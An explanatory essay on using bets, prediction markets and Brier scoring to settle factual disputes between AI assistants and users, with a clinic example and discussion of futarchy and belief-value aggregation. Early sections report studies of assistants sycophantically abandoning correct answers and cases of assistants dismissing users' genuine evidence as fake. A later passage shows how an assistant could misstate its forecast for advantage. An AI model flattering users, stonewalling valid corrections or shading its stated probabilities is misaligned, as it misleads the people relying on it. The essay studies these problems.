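# Using prediction markets and betting to settle disagreements between AI systems and their users

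## A factual dispute between an assistant and its user, and the idea of betting on it

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out depending on whether a stated event happens. Such markets have covered elections, film awards and company sales, and people usually read a contract's price as the probability of the event. The same idea might be useful in conversations with AI systems. Sooner or later, a user of an assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini states something that contradicts the assistant's information, and the two could bet on the fact if they cannot agree on it.

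When an assistant thinks its user's claim is probably false, it can yield, insist, or propose a test that both sides accept in advance. There is plenty of evidence that assistants yield and some that they insist, but neither response tells the user much about who is right.

### Yielding

Sycophancy is a model's excessive tendency to agree with its user. In November 2026 UNESCO, the United Nations education and science agency, and University College London presented a report on AI models and climate science that included a test of it. The researchers took answers that 15 models had got right and objected to them, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and then by presenting fabricated evidence. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), every model gave way, and some even denied that carbon dioxide is the chief cause of global warming. When a model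 did change its answer, it did so at the first objection about 80% of the time. This figure covers only the answers that changed, so it doesn't measure how often the models abandoned a correct answer.

The report also gives no results by model for this experiment, as Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, points out. Illingworth ran a similar test on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with 27 conversations in all, and only one of the three gave way. That is too few conversations to rank the products, but larger experiments also show wide differences between models. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four frontier models multiple-choice questions along with a suggestion that contradicted the model's first answer. When the suggestion came from the user, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 only 21%. (These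 are not rates of giving way to error. In half of the questions the model had started out wrong and the suggestion was correct.)

Opus 5 is not simply the better behaved of the two, because it also resisted suggestions from more credible sources, such as a textbook or an expert. It adopted these only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, and it was less likely to change its answer when it should have. Instructions against sycophancy likewise made models less responsive to both users and reliable sources. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the models treat a user's bare assertion as evidence and give it too much weight. Flattery does not seem to be the main cause, since models followed a user's wrong suggestion about as often when told that only a private grader would see the answer. If this conclusion is right, a developer who makes an assistant less easily swayed by users risks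 making it harder to correct.

A concession is also a poor guide to how confident the model was. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models at successive stages of training. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the base models, which have only learned to predict text, but present in every version with further training. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of those later versions gave up answers they were confident in as often as answers they were less sure of. Users may also miss a model's objection. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) gave models false statements in five languages, including English and Yoruba, and found that the replies tended to obscure the correction with affirmative phrasing and hedges.

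### Insisting

In the best-known case of a model refusing to accept a correction, Google's Gemini 3 would not believe that the year was 2025. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, had access to the model in November 2025, a day before its release. Its training data ran only through 2024. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* recounts that when Karpathy showed it news articles, images and search results, the model called them AI-generated fakes and listed the "dead giveaways". Karpathy had forgotten to turn on its search tool. Once it was on, Gemini 3 looked up the news, accepted the date and apologized.

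The story comes from Karpathy's own posts, but at least one other user saw something similar. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a newsletter writer describes asking the model to edit nonfiction about recent events. According to its summarized reasoning, the model treated the text as fiction because of the 2025 date.

ChatGPT 5.2 made a similar mistake in January 2026. In *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*, Earp (2026) describes asking it why the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado had won the prize. It answered that she had not. Earp then pasted in a *New York Times* sentence mentioning her award, and ChatGPT replied that the newspaper was "factually wrong" and had perhaps confused the Nobel with the Sakharov Prize, a European Parliament award that Machado had also won.

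Not every such error comes from stale data. In a video that Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User*, describes, ChatGPT's voice mode maintained that the word "seventeen" has three e's, even after spelling it out several times. (An OpenAI employee said that the voice mode was running an older model and had not passed the question to a stronger one.)

Betting on any of these disputes would have made little sense, because a web search, a list of laureates or a careful count was enough to settle them. But the cases show that an assistant sticking to its answer is no better evidence of who is right than an assistant giving in, and that a model can explain away good evidence when it comes from the user.

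Whoever controls an assistant can end a disagreement by changing the assistant, even when the assistant is right. On September 29, 2026, the US government launched a chatbot at America.gov, which promptly contradicted several of President Trump's claims, including a false one about the 2020 election. The White House responded that the chatbot would be "updated", according to Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026). Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026) reports that a day later the CNN fact-checker Daniel Dale found that it no longer seemed to correct the president. This dispute was with the assistant's owner, not an ordinary user, but it bears on any proposed test, which helps only if both sides commit to it beforehand and neither can change it once the answer looks unwelcome.

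### A bet about missed appointments

Many disagreements at work are about something nobody can look up yet. Suppose a clinic manager plans to replace reminder phone calls with text messages. The clinic's AI assistant estimates an 80% chance that patients will miss more than 12% of appointments over the next 90 days if the clinic makes the switch. The manager estimates a 30% chance.

Putting probabilities on the dispute makes it clear what the two sides disagree about. Without them, the assistant might have written that text messages "may carry some risk", the manager might have replied that patients prefer them, and it would have been hard to tell whether they disagreed at all. Now there is a threshold, a period and a gap of 50 percentage points between their estimates. Each side has also admitted that it could be wrong. The manager, for example, accepts that missed appointments could pass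 12% but thinks they probably won't.

The assistant and the manager can bet using a contract that pays $1 if the missed-appointment rate exceeds 12% in the 90 days after the switch, and $0 if it does not. The contract is worth 80 cents on the assistant's estimate and 30 cents on the manager's, so both should be willing to trade at any price in between. If the assistant buys it from the manager for 55 cents, each expects to gain 25 cents on average, though they cannot both be right. If the rate exceeds 12%, the manager pays out $1 after receiving 55 cents and so loses 45 cents. Otherwise, the assistant loses the 55 cents it paid. They could also bet points or play money, which makes more sense when one party has no bank account.

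Both forecasts assume that the clinic makes the switch, so this is a conditional contract. If the clinic keeps the phone calls, the trade is void and the buyer gets a refund.

This bet between two parties becomes a prediction market when others can trade too, perhaps the receptionists, managers of other clinics or other AI systems. The argument for taking the resulting price seriously is that traders can profit by correcting it when it is wrong. In an FAQ on prediction markets, the blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an election contract that costs 30 cents when a respected forecaster puts the chance at 90%. Anyone who trusts the forecaster should keep buying, which pushes the price up, until it reaches 90 cents.

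The argument holds only if traders can make enough money by correcting a wrong price. The same FAQ describes a market that gave humans a 25% chance of reaching Mars by 2024. The blogger was sure they would not, but the market held only about $100, and correcting the price would have meant tying up money for a year to earn about $33. Nobody bothered, so the price stayed wrong. Fees also discourage traders from correcting prices, as do doubts about whether a market will pay out or resolve the question correctly. A market on one clinic's missed appointments would probably be at least as small, so it is safer to treat its price as the view of a few interested people than as the view of a crowd.

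### Scoring the two forecasts

The assistant and the manager can compare their forecasts by Brier score as well as by money won or lost. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. If the rate exceeds 12%, the assistant's score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the manager's is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. The table gives the scores for both outcomes.

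| | Rate exceeds 12% | Rate does not exceed 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant (80%) | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Manager (30%) | 0.49 | 0.09 |

For comparison, a forecaster who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so the assistant's worst possible score here is 0.64, compared with 0.49 for the manager.

One result is weak evidence of who has better judgment. Even if the assistant's 80% is exactly right, there is one chance in five that the rate stays at or below 12% and the manager gets the better score. Good judgment gives an advantage only on average. If 80% is right, the assistant's expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, and the manager's is 0.41. If 30% is right, the expected scores are 0.46 for the assistant and 0.21 for the manager.

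For the same reason, a single dispute cannot establish calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Suppose the assistant has made 50 forecasts at 80%. If about 40 of those events happened, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 25 did, the manager would be right to discount its 80% forecasts. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. If half of all the events happen, a forecaster who always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which events are more likely. The Brier score rewards both calibration and probabilities that separate the events that happen from those that do not.

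### Informing, settling and deciding

The clinic could use a market in three different ways, and they make quite different demands on it.

The most modest use of a market is to inform the parties. The market opens before the manager decides, and its price is one more piece of evidence. If the contract trades at 70 cents, the manager may go ahead with text messages anyway, but has a reason to ask what the buyers know. The price can also correct an assistant that is missing a crucial piece of information, as Gemini 3 was with its search tool off, by showing that informed traders disagree with it. A price is attractive in this role because it is a single number that comes from neither side. Nobody has to act on it, so an error in the price does limited damage.

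A market can also settle who was right. For this purpose the result matters more than the price, and the parties need someone to rule on whether the event happened, a step known as resolution. In the clinic's case the ruling comes 90 days after the switch, too late to help with the original decision, but it adds to a record that can show over many disputes how much weight the assistant's warnings deserve. If the manager heeds the warning and keeps the phone calls, however, the contract is void and nobody finds out whether the warning was sound, which leaves a gap in the record.

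The most ambitious use is to base the clinic's decision on the prices. For example, the manager might promise to choose whichever option has the lower chance, according to the market, of a missed-appointment rate above 12%. This requires a second contract, conditional on keeping the phone calls, because the rate could exceed 12% either way and the price for text messages alone doesn't show whether they are worse. It also requires a much better market, because an error in the price now leads directly to a bad decision, and anyone who cares about the choice, including the assistant, has a reason to try to move the price.

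A decision market is a set of conditional contracts, one for each possible action, whose prices determine which action to take. Futarchy, a proposal by the economist Robin Hanson, would use decision markets in government. People would vote on the measure of success, and market prices would determine which policies to adopt.

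## Separating the factual part of a dispute from the values in it

In futarchy, voters choose the values and traders make the forecasts. Any scheme that uses a bet to settle an argument about what to do needs a similar division, and decision theory supplies one. A person judging an action estimates the probability of each possible outcome and decides how much that outcome would be worth to them, which is called its utility. Multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding up the results gives the action's expected utility.

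Two people can disagree about an action because they assign different probabilities to its outcomes, value those outcomes differently, or both. A bet addresses only the probabilities. If a clinic tries a change that gives its receptionists more time, its records will show after 90 days how many patients missed their appointments, but not how many missed appointments are acceptable in exchange for that time.

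### Finding out what the dispute is about

The clinic manager could accept the assistant's 80% forecast and still switch to text messages. Suppose both agree that the clinic has a 20% chance of a missed-appointment rate above 12% if it keeps its phone calls. The manager values the staff time that text messages would save at $6,000 over the 90 days, and the harm of passing 12% at $8,000. If the assistant is right, switching raises the chance of that harm from 20% to 80%, for an expected cost of 0.6 × $8,000 = $4,800. That is less than the $6,000 in staff time saved, so the manager should still switch.

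More generally, if p is the chance of passing 12% after a switch, switching is worthwhile when (p − 0.2) × harm is less than $6,000, so the break-even probability is 0.2 + 6,000/harm. The table shows how the choice depends on the harm.

| Harm of passing 12% | Break-even probability | Choice at 30% | Choice at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | 95% | Switch | Switch |
| $20,000 | 50% | Switch | Keep calls |
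| $100,000 | 26% | Keep calls | Keep calls |

The gap between 30% and 80% affects the choice only in the middle row, where the break-even probability lies between the two forecasts. A simple test before anyone bets is therefore to ask each side whether it would change its choice if it accepted the other's probabilities.

If both would change their minds in response to a forecast, the dispute is about facts, and a good forecast could end it. If neither would, they disagree about values, and a bet would not settle the dispute. Some cases are mixed. Suppose the manager puts the harm at $20,000 and the assistant's recommendation is based on $100,000, perhaps because the clinic's owner has told it to put patients' health first. A market price near 80% should persuade the manager to keep the phone calls, but the assistant would still recommend them at a price near 30%.

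Assistants often give way when users object, so the test works better if the user asks what the assistant would recommend if the chance were 30%, rather than telling it that the chance is 30%. People's answers are not fully reliable either, since someone who promises to change course may find new reasons not to. Hanson once concluded from studies of experts that values determine most policy opinions almost entirely, which would make the test nearly useless in politics. The blog post *Hanson's Mistake* calls his summary of those studies misleading and reports his admission that many studies find the expected correlation between beliefs about how the world works and views on policy.

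An apparent value may also rest on another belief. If the manager cares about staff time because overworked receptionists quit, part of the $6,000 reflects a forecast about resignations, which the two sides could also bet on. Asking why an outcome matters can uncover such forecasts before anyone concludes that the dispute is about values.

### Hanson's case and Cowen's objection

Hanson's *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2000) starts from the claim that democracies fail largely because they don't gather and use the information people already have. Voters in an election have to decide both what they want and how to get it, and few know much about the second question. Speculative markets reward people who know something and penalize those who only think they do. In a 2023 Clearer Thinking interview, *Systems of governance built on prediction markets*, Hanson describes every decision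 as a combination of information and values. Hanson thinks that the information part goes wrong most often and that reform should therefore replace only that part.

Monetary policy is one of Hanson's more persuasive examples. Specialists sometimes disagree about how much weight to give unemployment, inflation and growth, but Hanson says they mostly disagree about which interest rates and rules would produce good results. Where that is true, a market could address most of the dispute even if the values remain unsettled. Hanson also argues that the method favors no ideology, because it could lead to extreme socialism or to a minimal state, depending on what voters want and what traders expect to achieve it.

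In the blog post *Where do I disagree with Robin Hanson?* (2007), Hanson's colleague Tyler Cowen wrote, "I don't think values and beliefs can be so easily separated," and added that Hanson is too ready to treat facts as separable from theories and frameworks. Cowen also thinks democracy matters less for finding the best policies than for letting people express themselves and maintaining morale and cohesion. Hanson replied that he had never called the separation easy, and agreed that government has purposes besides choosing policies.

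The point about cohesion matters little in a clinic, where the manager only wants to know whether patients will turn up, but the point about separating facts from values applies there as much as in a parliament. Cowen's post doesn't develop this second point, but economists and philosophers have worked on two precise versions of it. One concerns groups whose members differ in both beliefs and values, and the other concerns the judgments that go into a forecast.

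### Combining the beliefs and values of a group

A person can judge probabilities and values separately, then combine them to choose the option with the highest expected utility. A group can try to do the same by combining its members' probabilities into a group probability and their values into a group value. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved that this procedure cannot always meet two modest-sounding requirements unless the group simply adopts one member's beliefs. The first requirement is that the group adopt any probability on which all members agree. The second, Pareto optimality, is that the group never choose an option when every member prefers another.

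Philippe Mongin proved a related theorem in 1995 and restated it informally in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015). The theorem assumes that each member of a group satisfies Leonard Savage's axioms for rational choice, and so acts as if maximizing expected utility. An observer who chooses for the group satisfies the same axioms and also follows the Pareto principle, which means that if every member prefers one option to another, so does the observer. If the members disagree enough about both probabilities and values, the observer must copy one member's probabilities or one member's values. Under a stronger version of the principle, which also covers cases where some members are indifferent, the observer has no consistent way to choose.

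These results matter for any plan to take forecasts from a market and values from a vote or a manager, because such a plan separates beliefs from values much as Hylland and Zeckhauser assume. The match is not exact, because a market price also depends on how much money each trader has and what else the trader stands to gain or lose. Unless one person's beliefs always prevail, the plan can reject something that everyone involved wants.

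That sounds like a serious defect, but it depends on why everyone wants it.

### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

Suppose the clinic is considering online booking. The manager wants fewer visits, because the staff is overworked, and thinks there is an 80% chance that online booking will reduce them. The owner has instructed the assistant to pursue more visits, and the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that online booking will increase them and a 30% chance that it will reduce them. The manager and the assistant each score their preferred result as 10 points and the opposite result as −10. Installing the system subtracts 1 point from each score either way, and doing nothing scores 0.

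| | Chance of fewer visits | Worth if fewer | Worth if more | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 80% | 9 | −11 | 5 |
| Assistant | 30% | −11 | 9 | 3 |
| Average of the two | 55% | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Both recommend the system. But a group that averages their probabilities and their values rejects it, because one side's gain always cancels the other's loss, leaving only the installation cost. The average worth is −1 whatever happens to visits, so no forecast could change the group's decision.

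Mongin uses the term "spurious unanimity" for cases where people share a preference but not the reasons for it. In Mongin's example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a richer neighbor, and an international organization is willing to pay for it. Some people want the bridge because they expect it to end a way of life they consider backward. The others cherish that way of life and expect the bridge to bring a few conveniences without threatening it. Mongin argues that because these reasons conflict, the unanimous preference gives the organization no reason either to build the bridge or not to build it.

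*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) makes the same point with a duel. Two gentlemen each value winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Each is at least 85% sure of winning. At 85%, the expected value of fighting is 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10, so both prefer to fight. But their chances of winning can't both be that high, and whoever wins, their combined value is −4, compared with 0 if they don't fight.

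The 2004 paper also shows how to avoid the impossibility results by applying the Pareto principle only to choices between options whose outcomes have probabilities that everyone agrees on. This restriction allows, and in the paper's model requires, the group's probabilities to be a weighted sum of the members' probabilities and its values to be a weighted sum of their values. So a group can coherently separate beliefs from values, though the theorems show that it can't then honor every unanimous preference. It seems reasonable to give up unanimous preferences that depend on contradictory forecasts.

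Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, also requires that the group revise its beliefs correctly when new evidence arrives. Under this requirement, values should still combine as a weighted sum, but probabilities have to combine geometrically, which means multiplying them (with weights as exponents) and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With equal weights, the clinic's original forecasts of 80% and 30% combine to about 57%, compared with an ordinary average of 55%.

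Any fixed formula for combining people's probabilities can go badly wrong when they have private information, as an example from Mongin shows. Two people each draw a ball from an urn in which 10% of the balls are white, note its color and put it back. An observer who sees neither ball asks each person for the probability that the number of white balls drawn is even (zero or two). Someone who drew a white ball will answer 10%, since the number is even only if the other person also drew white. If both answer 10%, the average is 10%, but the observer can work out that both drew white, so the number is certainly even.

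Once the two people hear each other's answers, they can work this out too. This is a reason to use a market rather than a simple poll, because traders see the price and can revise their views. It is also a reason for the assistant and the manager to exchange evidence before they bet.

In the online-booking case, a good forecast that both sides accepted would start a dispute. The manager wants the system only if the chance of fewer visits is above 55%, while the assistant recommends it only if the chance is below 45%. If a market put the chance at 70%, the assistant would drop its recommendation, and the conflict between the manager's aims and the owner's would become visible. Knowing about the conflict is useful, but the market can't resolve it. And nobody would have thought to set up a market, since the two sides seemed to agree.

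### Bets that rest only on differing beliefs

The same reasoning casts doubt on bets. Economists usually count a voluntary trade as an improvement because both sides prefer it. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) argues that this is less convincing when the trade depends on a disagreement about facts.

- Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas. Each has one of each fruit, and they swap so that Alice has two apples and Bob two bananas.
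- Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is one-third. They bet a dollar each.
- Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose its $1 million investment if it fails. Agnes gives it a 90% chance but can't bear the risk. Barry, an investor, gives it only 30% but puts up the money for half of the profit.

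The fruit trade is unobjectionable, because tastes can't be wrong. Ann and Bill can't both be right about oil, and no single probability would lead both to expect a profit. Agnes and Barry disagree even more sharply, but their deal doesn't depend on the disagreement. At Barry's 30% probability of success, the investment has an expected return of 0.3 × $5 million − 0.7 × $1 million = $800,000, and Agnes gains a chance to get rich without risking any money.

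The paper turns this into a condition called no-betting Pareto dominance. A change counts as an improvement only if everyone it affects prefers it given their own beliefs, and if they would also all prefer it under some single set of probabilities. Nobody has to hold those probabilities. The condition permits the start-up deal and rules out the oil bet.

It also rules out the clinic bet at 55 cents. If the true chance is above 55%, the assistant can expect to gain and the manager to lose, and below 55% the reverse is true. At exactly 55%, neither can expect to gain.

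The bet can still be a good idea, but its benefit has to come from something other than the payoffs, such as a better decision about reminders or a record of whose forecasts to trust. Play money or points would serve those purposes without any real harm to the loser. The argument against betting is stronger when two people bet heavily on a question that affects nobody's decision.

Not everyone accepts the distinction between tastes and beliefs behind this condition. On one reading of Savage's theory, probabilities are only part of a mathematical description of someone's choices, so the oil bet is no more suspect than the fruit trade. Gilboa and colleagues reply that people treat the two differently in practice. It makes sense to ask an expert how likely something is, or to criticize a forecast as wishful thinking, but not to ask an expert what one's tastes should be. This is also a good reason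 to let a market inform the manager's probabilities but not their priorities. In *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson suggest that the condition is too strict for people who are too uncertain to settle on definite probabilities.

### How much evidence is enough

The other precise version of Cowen's objection comes from the philosophy of science. In "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953), Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

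An assistant that flatly tells the manager "text messages will push missed appointments above 12%" makes this kind of judgment. It has decided its evidence is good enough to assert the claim, and so has taken a view, perhaps unintentionally, on whether a false alarm is worse than a missed warning. The manager can't tell from the sentence what that view was.

In "Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses" (1956), Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave decisions to others. The same hypothesis can matter to people with different things at stake. A physician and a veterinarian, for example, may need very different degrees of assurance about the same batch of vaccine, so no single standard of acceptance could suit both. Betting on a dispute follows Jeffrey's advice. The assistant gives a probability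 of 80%, and the manager compares it with a break-even probability of 50% or 95%, depending on what is at stake for the clinic.

Rudner had anticipated this answer and objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 80% still accepts the hypothesis that 80% is the right figure. Jeffrey could respond that being 80% confident of something is different from accepting a statement about one's confidence. That seems logically right, but a forecaster still has to decide when to stop gathering evidence and what to do with ambiguous cases.

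Heather Douglas discussed such cases in "Inductive Risk and Values in Science" (2000), using research on whether dioxins cause cancer in rats. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed malignant tumors. Classifying borderline slides as malignant makes it less likely that a real danger goes unnoticed, but it makes unnecessary regulation more likely. These choices come before anyone calculates a probability, and they affect the result. The assistant faces similar choices when it studies other clinics' records, such as whether to count a patient who arrived 20 minutes late and was sent home as having missed the appointment.

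So reporting probabilities escapes Rudner's argument at the last step, where someone decides whether to act, but not at the earlier steps that Douglas describes. Scoring forecasts helps with some of those. Suppose the assistant's evidence supports 60%, but it reports 80% because it considers a missed warning worse than a false alarm. If p is the probability the evidence supports and q is the one reported, the expected Brier score is

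p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The term p(1 − p) doesn't depend on the reported probability q, so the forecaster does best by reporting q = p. An honest 60% has an expected score of 0.24, which is better than the 0.28 for the cautious 80%. Over many forecasts, a habit of exaggerating dangers would show up in the record, and a bettor with the same habit would lose money. This scoring gives a forecaster a reason to keep its values out of its probabilities, including any values that have influenced how it handles ambiguous evidence.

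However, scoring a forecast doesn't reveal value judgments in the question. If the contract counts late arrivals as missed appointments, both the forecast and the final result will include them. The forecast can be perfectly calibrated and still describe something the manager doesn't care about.

### Why 12%?

Someone has to choose the 12% threshold in the clinic's contract, and that choice can determine which option looks better even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose everyone now agrees that phone calls would give a 70% chance of an 11% rate and a 30% chance of a 13% rate. They also agree that text messages would give an 80% chance of an 11% rate and a 20% chance of a 20% rate, because the messaging system might fail.

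| Measure | Phone calls | Text messages | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the rate exceeds 12% | 30% | 20% | Text messages |
| Chance the rate exceeds 15% | 0% | 20% | Phone calls |
| Expected rate | 11.6% | 12.8% | Phone calls |

With a threshold of 12%, a rate of 13% counts as just as bad as a rate of 20%. This might suit a clinic that loses a bonus at 12%, but not one that mainly wants to avoid a disaster. A clinic could instead trade a contract that pays in proportion to the rate, so that the price gives the expected rate. But basing the decision on the expected rate assumes that each extra percentage point does the same amount of harm, which is also a value judgment.

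The choice of what to count matters just as much. Suppose the clinic has 1,000 appointments, 100 of them for elderly patients, and every age group misses 12% of its appointments with phone calls. After the switch to text messages, the rate falls to 9% among younger patients but rises to 30% among the elderly, some of whom don't read texts. The clinic now has 81 + 30 = 111 missed appointments, or 11.1%. The contract pays nothing and the manager's forecast gets the better score, although elderly patients miss appointments two and a half times as often as before. A missed cancer check also counts the same as a missed flu shot in the overall rate.

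National welfare measures raise the same issue on a larger scale. Hanson suggests that a country using futarchy could measure welfare by adding up a weighted figure for each of several groups of citizens, and notes that changing the weights might produce affirmative action or discrimination. The country would also have to decide how much foreigners, animals and possible future children count. Hanson acknowledges that legislators could write a policy into the measure. If they wanted a certain road, they could add a large bonus to measured welfare for building it, and traders would then have to predict that the road would raise measured welfare. Hanson would have courts forbid this, as they now forbid tax laws that single out one person too directly. Courts could easily spot the cruder cases, but they would find it much harder to recognize a threshold of 12% instead of 15% as a policy choice.

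Cowen's objection is most convincing here. Once the clinic has chosen a measure, a threshold and a period, the probability of the event doesn't depend on what anyone wants. But there is no neutral way to choose them. If the assistant drafts the contract, as it easily might, it makes some of those choices for the manager.

The clinic can limit the problem by asking about several outcomes separately, such as the overall rate of missed appointments, the rate among elderly patients and the hours staff spend on reminders. The manager can then weigh the forecasts against one another. This works well when the market only informs the decision. If market prices will determine whether the clinic uses phone calls or text messages, the manager has to decide before trading starts how many staff hours a missed appointment is worth.

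## Setting the odds, the stakes and the market price

Once the manager and the assistant agree on what their contract measures, they need to set a price and decide how many contracts to trade. At 55 cents, halfway between their forecasts, each expects to gain 25 cents per contract. Any other price between 30 and 80 cents splits the same 50 cents less evenly. At 75 cents, for example, the manager expects to gain 45 cents and the assistant 5.

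Setting the price at the midpoint of the two stated probabilities rewards each side for misstating its forecast. Suppose the assistant believes 80%, the manager believes 30%, and they trade one contract that pays $1 if the event happens. If both report their true forecasts, the price is 55 cents and the assistant's expected gain is 25 cents. If the assistant says 60% instead, the price falls to 45 cents and its expected gain rises to 35 cents. The manager can get the same increase by claiming to believe 50%.

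Payments based on Brier scores remove this temptation. Whoever has the worse score pays the other the difference in dollars. Neither side can affect the other's score, so each maximizes its expected payoff by reporting the probability it believes. With forecasts of 80% from the assistant and 30% from the manager, the manager pays 0.49 − 0.04 = 45 cents if the missed-appointment rate exceeds 12%, and the assistant pays 0.64 − 0.09 = 55 cents if it doesn't. These are the same payments as for one contract at 55 cents, but the size of the bet now depends on how far apart the forecasts are. If the forecasts are p and q, with p the higher, the rule is equivalent to trading 2(p − q) contracts at the midpoint. An assistant that believes 80% but says 60% still gets a lower price, but on only 0.6 of a contract, so its expected gain falls from 25 cents to 21.

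An assistant may also quote odds that contradict each other. Suppose it gives an 80% chance that the rate exceeds 12% and, in a separate conversation, a 30% chance that it doesn't. The manager could sell it a contract on each outcome for a total of $1.10 and would owe exactly $1 whatever happened. A set of bets that guarantees a profit like this is called a Dutch book.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the chances that stock returns would fall in various ranges, with each question in a separate session. In one case, a model gave two neighboring ranges chances of 40% and 38%, but gave the combined range 82% rather than 78%. A bettor could have made a guaranteed profit averaging 0.2 cents per dollar staked against the most coherent model and 20 cents against the least coherent. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores between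 0.197 and 0.216. Irrelevant details in the prompt could make the contradictions ten times worse. Before betting, the manager should ask for the probability in several wordings, including the probability of the opposite result. If the answers range from 60% to 90%, the assistant doesn't have a settled forecast of 80%.

### Why an offer to bet is evidence

If the assistant readily offers to buy at 55 cents, the manager has reason to wonder what information it has. The mathematician Robert Aumann took this reasoning further in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). He considered two people with the same prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. He proved that if their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know something, each knows that the other knows it,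 and so on without end.

Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin that may be biased. Two people start by considering every degree of bias equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. Suppose one gets heads and the other gets tails. The first now puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two-thirds, and the second puts it at one-third. When they tell each other these numbers, both can work out that the coin has landed once on each side and move to one-half. If neither knows how many tosses the other has made, a single exchange may not be enough, but repeated exchanges will eventually bring them to the same estimate.

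*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) cites computer scientist Scott Aaronson's result that two such people can reach approximate agreement after a number of messages that depends only on how closely and how reliably they want to agree.

Economists have applied the same reasoning to trade. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, give an example of two people, here called Yasmin and Noah, who consider betting a dollar on a yes-or-no question. Yasmin would bet on yes and Noah on no. One of five signals occurs, and both know what each signal implies, but they can only partly tell which one occurred.

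| Signal | Chance of the signal | Chance of "yes" given the signal | Yasmin knows it is | Noah knows it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose signal 3 occurs. Yasmin's information puts the probability of "yes" at two-thirds, and Noah's puts the probability of "no" at two-thirds, so both want to bet. But each should also consider when the other would refuse. Noah would never bet on "no" after signal 1. So if Yasmin knows that the signal is 1 or 2 and Noah accepts, the signal must be 2, and her chance of winning is only 25%. She should therefore refuse, as she should after signal 5. By the same reasoning, Noah should refuse when he knows that the signal is 4 or 5. Both would therefore accept only after signal 3, and the bet is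 then even, so anyone even slightly averse to risk would decline it.

Milgrom and Stokey proved a general version, now known as the no-trade theorem. Suppose people have already made all the trades they want for reasons such as insurance, and agree on how to interpret new evidence. Then private information can't lead them to a trade that everyone knows everyone would accept.

People do bet, and one explanation is that they start from different priors, contrary to the theorems' assumptions. Aumann mentions the economist John Harsanyi's view that differences in probability should come only from differences in information, but also notes that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree heartily. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson asks what grounds anyone has for favoring their own prior, when it could have been switched with someone else's at birth. That is a good argument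 for humility, but it doesn't give two people the same prior. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) considers a shared prior unlikely even between two humans and too much to expect between an AI system and everyone it works with.

People may also suspect each other of bias or overrate themselves. Hanson adds that some people bet to show off their expertise, as they might in a bar.

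The clinic's manager has another reason to be cautious, because Aumann's exchange works only if each person trusts the probabilities the other states. If the assistant drops from 80% to 50% on hearing the manager's 30%, it may have learned something or may just be deferring, as assistants often do. The two should write down their forecasts before either sees the other's, then exchange evidence and revise. If their forecasts still differ, the difference is worth betting on.

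### Betting with influence instead of money

A bet can also change how much each side's forecasts count in later decisions. Suppose the assistant and the manager each start with a weight of 0.5, and the assistant gives a probability of 0.8 that the rate will exceed 12% while the manager gives 0.3. After the result, they multiply each side's weight by the probability that side gave to the actual outcome, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. If the rate exceeds 12%, the assistant's weight rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3) = 0.73. Otherwise it falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.7) = 0.22.

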